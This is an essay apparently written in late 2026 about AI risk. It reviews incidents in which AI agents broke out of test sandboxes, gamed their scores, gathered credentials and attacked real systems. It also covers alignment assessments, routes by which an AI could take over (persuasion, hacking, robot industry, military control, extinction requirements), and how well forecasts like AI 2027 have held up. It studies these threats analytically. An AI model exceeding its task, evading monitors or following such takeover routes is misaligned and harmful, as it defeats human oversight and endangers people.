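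The safeguards failed again a month later. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its safety argument for the run had assumed this couldn't happen. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its most advanced training had no live internet access, and a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

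### Other companies

Claude models, like OpenAI's agents, have ended up where they shouldn't have been. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which they got into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. These cases are stronger evidence of careless testing than of Claude's goals, since an AI that believes its target is simulated has less reason to hold back.

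A test by Britain's AI Security Institute is harder to dismiss. The institute deliberately allowed internet access while it tested Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

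### Beside the stories

The mechanism is the strongest match with *AI 2027*. Training rewarded results, and the agents learned to pursue a high score even when they knew that nobody wanted them to. Some also began to collect passwords, access and information because these might be useful to the group, whether or not they helped with the agent's own task. This looks like an early form of the change the scenario describes, in which an AI starts to pursue something as a goal in itself that it first pursued only as a means.

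OpenAI's agents had very different aims from Agent-4's. They were trying to score well on a test, and no evidence has emerged that they aimed to shape their successors or gain power over OpenAI. Agent-4 does good work, keeps quiet and waits, whereas OpenAI's agents caused an outage, broke into well-guarded companies and wrote down what they were doing. They most resemble Agent-3, which also tries to look good to its graders but never attacks anyone.

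The agents' readable reasoning also makes a better outcome more likely, as *AI 2027* acknowledges. In 2026 the investigators could follow much of the plot by reading what the agents wrote.

People at OpenAI behaved partly as the scenario predicts. In late May they saw odd behaviour with no obvious meaning, which is the kind of evidence OpenBrain's safety team has, and they continued training. OpenAI paused in August, only after its agents had attacked real companies. The committee in the story votes without evidence that clear, so the August pause doesn't show that a company would stop on suspicion alone. The September pause is better evidence that it might, because OpenAI stopped after a much smaller incident.

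OpenAI was also less secretive than OpenBrain. It published its own account of the attack and let outsiders examine the transcripts, although Hugging Face had already made the attack public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November, the company gave four outside groups, including METR, access to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenBrain does nothing like this until after the committee votes to slow down.

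Competition still limits how long anyone will stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, but neither was stopping. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and point out that countries have a growing stake in having the best systems. This case for continuing resembles the reasoning of OpenBrain's leaders.

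### Does alignment training work well enough?

Some of the evidence is reassuring. After its four incidents became known, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. In a test that OpenAI built after the attack, running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to break into the infrastructure around it more than 100-fold. During the attack itself, some agents refused to take part. On this evidence, today's models behave well nearly all the time, and the worst failures happen in tests that remove the usual protections and set impossible tasks.

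In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic makes the fullest case that its models are safe enough. It concludes that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a study of how it trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. It also argues that other safeguards would probably limit the damage if this conclusion were wrong.

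These arguments are less independent than they look. A model that was hiding its goals would also behave well in tests, so its record would look as good as an honest model's. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that their abilities or habits might change suddenly as the models grow. Anthropic also relied on Claude to judge the behaviour of other copies of Claude when it searched the transcripts. That is reasonable if Claude is honest, but OpenBrain comes to depend on Agent-3 in the same way.

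In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Claude models was probably low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Their review was fairly quick and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication but removed nothing.

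If METR is right, today's good record will be a poor guide to what happens next, because companies are working hardest to change the very thing that keeps people safe. A low rate of bad behaviour also helps less when there are many copies. If one copy in 100,000 would start something like the message board, three of Agent-4's 300,000 copies would do so, and in July a single agent's board attracted more than a thousand other agents.

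Readable reasoning could give an earlier warning, but only if it is honest. Forlini points out that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe its motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to lie in their reasoning. The July attack is consistent with that. Wijk and colleagues found that agents that aimed to falsify the record of their actions showed little inclination to disguise their reasoning, possibly because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning.

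OpenAI and its critics disagree about how fundamental the problem is. OpenAI plans to reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible, teach them to distrust instructions from other agents, and monitor them more closely. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that the company treats the problem as mostly an ordinary engineering one. If OpenAI is right, the new training should make such incidents rarer even as its models improve. If the critic is right, the training may remove only the crude cheating and leave models that are still willing to cheat and better at hiding it. Either way, OpenAI would at first see fewer incidents. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and adds that it "might be the last one we get".

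## How would an AI in a data centre gain power over people?

An AI that has fooled its makers is still a program running on chips that people own and supply with electricity. To change anything outside the data centre, it needs people or machines that will do what it tells them. In the takeover stories, the AI gets them in five ways: giving advice so good that people hand over authority, paying for help, breaking into computers, running a robot industry, and using force. Most stories combine several of these, and the order matters because an AI that people already trust can skip the steps most likely to expose it.

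### Authority given freely

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, officials give Agent-5 authority because its advice works. *AI 2027* leaves out irresistible persuasion, citing uncertainty about whether even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country. It says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and charm as an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

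Unlike any lobbyist, Agent-5 gives better and faster advice than anyone else. Many officials already believe that OpenBrain's models are safe, so Agent-5 only has to supply arguments for a view they hold. They are also preoccupied with voters, jobs and China. Within a few months, losing access to Agent-5 would feel to them like losing both their laptop and their best friend.

Armed forces have already begun to take this kind of advice. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base that was used in 2025 to build courses of action, the alternative plans that a military staff presents to its commander. The commander still chooses, but whoever writes the options has a good deal of influence over the choice.

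Self-defence gives governments another reason to rely on AI. Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations?* compares governments to police officers, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI now finds so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to fix them in time, and auditors may soon need it to catch fraud committed by other AIs. Each of these uses is sensible, but a country that had adopted them all could no longer switch off its AI without exposing itself to everyone else's AI.

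The weak point of this route is that a minister who distrusts Agent-5 could put the same question to another company's model and compare the answers. In the story this doesn't help, because only DeepCent-2 is clever enough to see what is happening, and it joins the plot. If several leading companies were roughly equal, officials would have more second opinions, although models trained in similar ways might share the same faults.

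An AI might also need different methods to gain power under different governments. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* includes an argument that an AI could rule North Korea as a secret adviser but would need a democratic puppet in the United States. On this argument, the AI would struggle to take control of different countries at the same time, and a delay might let other AIs take over the remaining ones.

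### Money, hired help and hacking

Sable has no official position, so it steals money and hires people who don't know whom they are working for. This is plausible for small jobs, since someone who rents out a warehouse rarely needs to know the tenant's plans. Larger jobs are harder. A secret order for thousands of machines would involve suppliers, banks and customs officers, any of whom might ask questions, and an employer in hiding can't go to court when a supplier cheats it.

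Hacking is a faster route, and the events of 2026 have made it the easiest to take seriously. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Warns AI 'Worms' Could Soon Spread on Their Own* (2026) reports another, narrower warning from researchers at Amodei's company. They think small AI models could soon copy themselves from one badly secured household device to another, though current models are too unreliable. A cheap television can't run a model like Agent-4, so such a worm would be much less clever than the AIs in the stories, but it would still be very hard to remove from millions of homes.

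An AI that controlled the internet could stop payments, deliveries and phone calls, or threaten to. But it would need the same networks and power stations, which would limit how much it could damage them. Its best use of that control might be to confuse people for long enough to gain something more durable, as Christiano's agents do. The players in RAND's robot insurgency games wanted to prepare for such confusion. According to Smith and colleagues, their priorities were the ability to analyse an AI attack quickly, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed response plan.

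### The robot economy

People can stop an AI by refusing to work as long as it depends on them to run its power stations and make its chips. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo treated physical bodies and infrastructure as the main bottleneck once AGI exists in data centres.

*AI 2027* gets round the bottleneck by having existing factories converted to make robots, much as governments had car plants make tanks and aircraft during the Second World War. The robots help build better factories, which make more and better robots. At the start, people supply most of what the AI lacks. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the high pay.

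By the end of 2028, this robot economy is making a million robots a month. The authors think it would double in about a year if it had to do everything for itself, and sooner while it could trade with the rest of the world. Countries that develop unusually fast have sometimes doubled their economies in just under ten years. The authors expect one year mainly because a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than that. They add that plants and insects can double in weeks, so much faster growth is physically possible.

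A car factory buys its steel, electricity and electronics from thousands of other businesses, and the cars it makes can't make more cars. An economy that also had to reproduce its mines and chip plants would probably take longer than the comparison with a car factory suggests.

The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that robot production grows smoothly in line with the robot economy, starting from a million robots a month at the end of 2028.

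| | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly production, end of 2029 | 2 million | 1.4 million |
| Monthly production, end of 2030 | 4 million | 2 million |
| Robots made in 2029 | 17 million | 14 million |
| Robots made in 2030 | 35 million | 20 million |
| Total for the two years | 52 million | 35 million |

If production grew half as fast, the factories would still make two-thirds as many robots. If it never grew, they would make 24 million. So over two years, the doubling time matters less than whether anyone can reach a million robots a month in the first place.

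Factories around the world now install roughly half a million industrial robots a year. The story's figure of a million a month is 24 times that rate. Reaching it takes about four and a half doublings, or four and a half years at one doubling a year. The story allows about one year, so nearly all of the early growth has to come from converting factories that people have already built.

Raw materials need not limit that first stage. A million robots weighing 70 kilograms each would weigh 70,000 tonnes, less than 1% of the weight of the cars and trucks the world makes in a month. Precise motors, gears and sensors are more likely to run short, because car plants don't already make nearly enough of them.

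### What 52 million robots could replace

If each robot is as quick and skilled as a person and works 20 hours a day, every day, it does the work of three and a half people on a 40-hour week. At that rate, 52 million robots would do the work of about 180 million people, which is slightly more than the American workforce but only about a twentieth of the world's. With a two-year doubling time, the robots would do the work of about 120 million people.

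A robot workforce of either size could not run the world economy. It might run the much smaller part that an AI needs to keep itself going, such as power stations, data centres, chip plants and the mines that supply them. But the robots would need to be in the right places with the right skills and spare parts, and in the story most of the new capacity goes into building more factories. An AI that got rid of people too early could be unable to replace a specialised machine it depended on.

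The robots look more formidable as a military force, because they would outnumber the roughly two million members of the US armed forces by about 25 to one. Most would be built for factory work, but a robot's purpose depends partly on its software. RAND warns that millions of robots in ordinary use might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It also expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly.

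### Supply chains and secrecy

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that superintelligence is possible and that it could be misaligned. *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) objects to the next step in extinction scenarios. Kaveh writes that these scenarios tend to spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and then only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing.

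Kaveh thinks the writers treat the physical world as if an AI could hack it like a computer. A superintelligence can't duplicate global supply chains overnight, because moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time however clever the planner is. It also couldn't prepare a simultaneous attack on every continent without anyone noticing.

The underlying disagreement is about what intelligence can do. In chess, you can be sure that a much better player will beat you without knowing which moves they will make. Kaveh argues that this reasoning fails in the real world, where some things can't be predicted, and friction and shortages of material limit everyone and delay even the best plans.

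*AI 2027* has a good reply to Kaveh's objection about secrecy. Its AIs build almost everything in the open, with permission, investors and a popular government programme behind them. They use existing supply chains and expand them over two years. Only the preparations for the final attack are secret, and by then the agencies that might discover them are taking advice from the AIs. The objection is much stronger against Clippy and the escaped Sable, which have no such permission or backing.

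The chess argument can also favour people. A grandmaster who starts without most of the pieces will lose to a careful beginner, so an AI with only its intelligence might well lose to people who own all the factories. By 2029 in the story, though, the AI has most of the resources.

Kaveh's point about time is harder to answer. New mines and power lines often take years to build, and better planning can remove only some of that delay. If the robot economy needed ten years instead of two, the killing in *AI 2027* might come in the late 2030s. The delay wouldn't necessarily save anyone, because Consensus-1 is patient, but it would give people far longer to notice that something was wrong. A long build-up is especially risky for an AI that doesn't have every government on its side, since its new factories would be easy to bomb.

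### Would the military hand over control?

Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, makes the most detailed case against a forcible takeover. He sets out three ways an AI could overcome the armed forces: take control of their weapons, build its own, or persuade them not to fight. To persuade them, it might trick or threaten leaders into ordering their troops to stand down, or seize something so dangerous that nobody dares resist.

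Taking control of existing weapons would be difficult because people operate most of them and few are connected to the internet. The weapons are also widely spread, with the United States keeping about 750 bases abroad in some 80 countries and territories. Steckler, who was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones, says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and power grid. Today's military drones mostly have human pilots, and they need people on the ground to switch them on or launch them.

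For an AI to capture such a force, the military would have to replace much of it with machines that don't yet exist, and Steckler doubts that the military could do this quickly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. He argues that the change would take so long that people would become much more alert to the risks of AI along the way.

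Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed in the war with Iran even with help from AI. This is evidence that smarter targeting doesn't win wars by itself, but it is less relevant to an AI that could put millions of machines on the ground.

The best reply to Steckler is that an AI already trusted with armies and factories doesn't need to seize them. In *AI 2027*, American commanders give Agent-5 a role in the military because they believe China is about to overtake them. The new weapons come from new factories, so nobody has to rebuild the old force first. The old helicopters still work, but their crews have no reason to attack an AI that their government considers its greatest asset.

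Armies can also change quickly in a crisis. The United States still had mounted cavalry in the early 1940s, yet it built about 300,000 military aircraft by the end of the Second World War. But that took several years, and Steckler could fairly reply that today's military has no comparable war forcing it to change. The speed of change would then depend on whether fear of China, or of Chinese AI, had the same effect.

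Testing before deployment might stop a disloyal system from reaching the armed forces. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* expects the military to test carefully but warns that hidden loyalties could be very hard to detect, especially if the developer is far ahead of the people checking its work. The paper is mainly about small groups of people using AI to seize power, but the same weakness in testing would also help an AI acting for itself.

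None of these replies makes a very fast seizure of power plausible. In Christiano's scenario, which might take only six to twelve months, the agents would have little time to build a robot industry or wait for the military to modernise. They would have to rely mainly on the third way in Steckler's list, keeping leaders too confused, divided or frightened to act. That could work for a while, but their opponents would still have the helicopters.

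If seizing power is this hard, an AI might decide not to try. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily, in many different ways. An AI with only a modest chance of success has to weigh that chance against what it would lose by failing. It may do better by cooperating, or by waiting, as Agent-4 does, until people have made a takeover easier.

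### What extinction would require

In 2025 a RAND team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician published a study of whether AI could wipe out humanity, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

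The team looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. It concluded that some people would probably survive even if all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads were used, because the population is so large and widely spread. Disease was a more plausible threat, though a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, but much more powerful greenhouse gases could, if an AI had them made in huge quantities without being stopped.

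So the hypothesis didn't fully survive. Vermeer thinks extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible, and that it could not happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

- a goal that leads it to cause extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to get people's help and hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people, since it would have to hunt for survivors after society collapsed

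Vermeer still opposes shutting AI development down, because people would lose benefits they value to avoid a very uncertain disaster. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and investing in AI safety research.

Critics reply that an AI could take control first and kill people later. A commenter in the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that anyone who controls a population can do whatever they want with it, including having some people kill the others, as happened in many genocides. If people had lost control for good, the AI could take as long as it liked to find the last survivors. This is a good answer to the problem of remote communities, but it leaves open the difficulty of how the AI would gain control in the first place.

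Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* meets all four of Vermeer's conditions by 2030, after people have spent more than two years giving it and its predecessors almost everything they asked for. Even then, the story may make the final attack too easy. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) points out that medicine in the story has cured cancer and ageing by the beginning of 2029. By mid-2030, people ought to have wearable devices that can make and inject treatments for almost any infection or poison, and be able to manufacture the devices locally. This defence would work only if people could make and check the devices without relying on Consensus-1. Several competing AIs might give them that independence, which is a reason to doubt the scenario's assumption that the two most powerful AIs combine.

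### What lasting loss of control would require

Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* counts humanity as defeated if everyone has been killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. Only killing everyone is extinction, and the other two outcomes require much less of what Vermeer's team looked for.

| What the AI needs | To cause extinction | To take lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | One that leads it to kill everyone | Any goal that people might interfere with |
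| Physical power | A way to reach every community on Earth | Armed forces and vital services that obey it, or at least won't act against it |
| People's help | Until nobody can stop the attack | For as long as it depends on their work |
| Independence from people | Essential | Unnecessary while enough people keep working |

The last row matters because an AI could rule as human dictators do, before it had a single robot. A dictator can't personally run the railways or guard the prisons, and stays in power because enough people keep doing these jobs, partly because each expects the others to. The shortages and delays that Kaveh describes would keep an AI dependent on people, but it could still govern them.

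Such rule might not last, because the people it depended on could stop cooperating. Strikes and mutinies have brought down well-armed governments. An AI would be especially vulnerable if a few thousand power station workers could shut down its data centres. It could protect itself by watching communications and keeping opponents apart, or by making life comfortable enough that few people wanted to resist, as happens in *AI 2027*.

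Robots would remove people's last source of power, which is that the AI needs them to run the power stations and chip plants. Until robots can do that work, people could still take back control if enough of them realised what was happening and acted together. A slow robot build-up would give them longer to do so, even if the AI already had the government's complete trust.

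## How accurate have such scenarios been so far?

Daniel Kokotajlo has published two scenarios that are old enough to check against events. *What 2026 looks like* came out in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. Its last chapter describes 2026. *AI 2027* is 20 months old, which is long enough to check its first chapters.

### The 2021 scenario

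Kokotajlo wrote the earlier story for a workshop, one year at a time, and expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from it. He asked anyone who later criticized him for that divergence to produce a story they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

| | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | Companies turn text predictors into chatbots in 2022, and the hype is "insane" in 2023 | ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the hype followed |
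| Hit | America and China fight over chips, with export controls, in 2024 | They did, though the main controls began in 2022 |
| Hit | By 2025, having models run for longer before they answer matters more than making them bigger | Reasoning models and agents became the main way forward |
| Hit | In 2025, safety researchers tempt AIs to betray people and get confusing results | They did, and argued about what the results meant |
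| Hit | AI assistants become useful in 2026, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Assistants arrived on time, and chatbots have even more users |
| Miss | By 2026, AI propaganda and censorship have split the internet into separate political territories | Nothing on this scale happened |
| Miss | New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | The factories ran late, and the shortage got worse |
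| Miss | Nobody trains a substantially bigger model in 2024 | Some companies did |
| Miss | AI agents grow out of training on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | They grew out of training on coding, maths and web research |
| Miss | Kamala Harris wins the 2024 presidential election | Donald Trump won |

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo, who told her that he had looked at the technology of 2021 and kept asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text can be trained to chat, then to write notes to itself while it works, then to hand parts of a job to other models. He thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right.

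The story's correct predictions are mostly about what companies would do with language models, and the wrong ones are mostly about politics and factories. Clara Collier, an editor at the magazine Asterisk, suggested to Kokotajlo that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. He disagreed, saying that chip factories were only one case and that he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread. But chatbots spread through phones and computers that people already own, so their popularity is little evidence of how fast anyone can build a factory. The chip factories are the story's only real test of that, and they came later than predicted. This is only one case, but it counts against the robot factories that appear within a year in *AI 2027*.

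He accepts that he was probably wrong about propaganda, though he points out that subtle influence would be hard to detect. That may be so, but a prediction can't count as correct just because nobody can measure the effect.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer, an outside reader, graded 35 predictions from the first three years of the story. He judged 19 entirely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Accuracy fell over time, with seven of the nine predictions for 2022 entirely right, five of the ten for 2023, and seven of the 16 for 2024. One would expect this decline, since each year builds on guesses about the year before. Spicer had to decide which sentences counted as predictions, and he knew how things had turned out, so another grader might get somewhat different numbers.

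Scott Alexander says in *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who didn't know the date of the 2021 story could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. That is a fair description, but people went back to this story because it had done well, and it helped make Kokotajlo's name. If hundreds of people had written such stories in 2021, the best would look impressive even if they had all been guessing. Very few people did, however, and this story got too many separate things right for luck to be the whole explanation.

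### How the authors grade AI 2027

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule.

A pace of 1 means that progress matches the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June, two or three months later, but OpenAI took about six months, which is a pace of between a third and a half.

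The team did this for 15 predictions, sorted them into categories and averaged the categories. The choice of average matters because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. Averaging all 15 equally gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%, while averaging by category gives 58–66%. The team prefers averaging by category because the team is mainly unsure how capable AI will be for a given amount of computing power, and capabilities can be tracked directly.

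OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at an annual rate of about $20 billion compared with the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, were well behind. The team expected them to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which of the team's curves is used. METR's measurements for tasks that models complete 80% of the time were rising at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's original model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained the error described earlier. The published graph therefore made progress look a third slower than expected, when it was almost exactly as fast as the model implied.

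The most important measure, how much AI speeds up research on AI software, was also behind the scenario, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting point. By February it thought that AI had helped much less in early 2025 than it had assumed when writing the scenario, and that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what it had assumed for the start.

Some of the scenario's errors concern AI companies and their products. OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months in the story, but AI Futures Project put the real lead at two months at most. The smaller lead makes the pressure to keep going stronger than in the scenario, but it also makes it less likely that a single company's AI would have no serious rival. The team had also predicted that AI products would stop behaving as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024. It lists a possible counterexample from 2025,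 when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked it. The 2026 chapters also include nothing like the attack on Hugging Face, so the scenario was too optimistic on this point.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and used 75% to work out dates. Their biggest miss was public attention to AI, which had hardly risen on the survey question they had chosen. They also thought that China had not "woken up" as it does in the story, where the government takes over the country's AI research in mid-2026. This miss is serious because, in the story, China's waking up leads to the theft of Agent-2 and much of the fear that drives OpenBrain.

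The authors awarded these grades themselves, which is an obvious weakness. They chose the predictions and the weights, and used their own best guess for the actual speed-up from AI. Between February and August they removed old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly, so some of the rise from 65% to 75% may come from the change in method. However, they publish their workings, and they published the low February figure even though it was bad publicity for a scenario with a date in its title. Other people can repeat most of the calculation from public figures, but nobody outside the companies can do that for the speed-up.

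### What a slower pace does to the dates

In the story, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after April 2025, and superintelligence arrives 32 months after April 2025. If progress were slower, the time to each milestone would be the story's figure divided by the slower pace, expressed as a fraction of the story's pace.

| Pace | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 months: March 2027 | 32 months: December 2027 |
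| 0.75 | 31 months: November 2027 | 43 months: November 2028 |
| 0.65 | 35 months: March 2028 | 49 months: May 2029 |

Even the slower of the two paces delays superintelligence by less than a year and a half, so the two-year horizon would become about three years. People who took the 65% figure as a refutation of the scenario were therefore reading too much into it. A timing error of this size would matter a lot to a company planning its budget, but a government would need to make much the same preparations.

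A constant pace is only a convenient assumption. In February, AI Futures Project expected computing power for training and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly. Allowing for this, it moved its forecast for the transition from automated coding to superintelligence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But if AI starts to speed up research substantially, a scenario that has been running late can catch up within months.

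### Forecasts that moved both ways

The authors' forecasts have moved by years since the scenario came out. Since late 2025 they have mostly forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. This milestone is slightly easier to achieve than the scenario's superhuman coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
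|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, probably in 2027 | The same |

The AI 2027 team moved its dates later during 2025 because progress was slower than in the scenario. A trial by METR had found that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the change in January, quoting a post in which Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that the team's dates, already later than 2027 at publication, had moved a little further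 back. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, told the newspaper that many others had also moved their dates later as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had thought quite possible. He thought automation by then would probably take a large breakthrough. He wrote that the steady trend could also be a reason to think automation by 2033 more likely, but that this didn't outweigh the lack of unusually fast progress.

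In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed most of the delay in its forecast. The team still based its model's dates on time horizons, which had kept growing fast. By August it had added two other methods, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The third method, the team's favourite, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 100%. He guessed that this gain was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. Going from 100% to 1,900% takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date would be six months earlier, in November 2027, but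 this relies on employees judging their own speed accurately.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had supplied the main guesses for all three. Lifland and colleagues admit they may have unconsciously favoured the answers they already believed, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers.

Forecasts changed most sharply in November, mainly because of METR's report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027, and put the chance of an AI that could do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. According to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), the forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to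 about 2028.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report is evidence about only one step. It may show that AI will soon take over AI research, but people who expect superintelligence to take decades mostly doubt the next step, in which AI that is excellent at AI research produces AI that is excellent at everything else. They think this step requires data from other fields that may be slow to collect, and nothing METR found at Anthropic should change their minds about that. I think Tadepalli is right, which makes the forecast for white-collar work much less secure than the one for AI research.

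Mowshowitz thinks that the forecasts moved in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He also complains that the forecasts should have moved months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying how quickly they were working.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved by about two years between January and August, so the month given in any one update is too unstable to plan around. Forecasters are supposed to revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, and revising in both directions is better than revising in only one. The forecasts have also become harder to grade, because since August they have been based on the assumption that companies go as fast as the technology allows. A delay caused by a deliberate pause would therefore not count against them.

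### How other forecasters did

Other forecasters have often expected too little progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey by the AI Digest in which 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. They predicted benchmark scores well. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best model got 40.7%. Like the *AI 2027* team, they were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They were too pessimistic about a test of hacking skill, on which they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%.

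The forecasters were much less accurate about AI's effects outside the lab. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, about half the real figure of $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real share. They underestimated revenue even though they already took AI very seriously and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

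Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey also used an out-of-date starting figure, though Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct one would have given only $19.2 billion.

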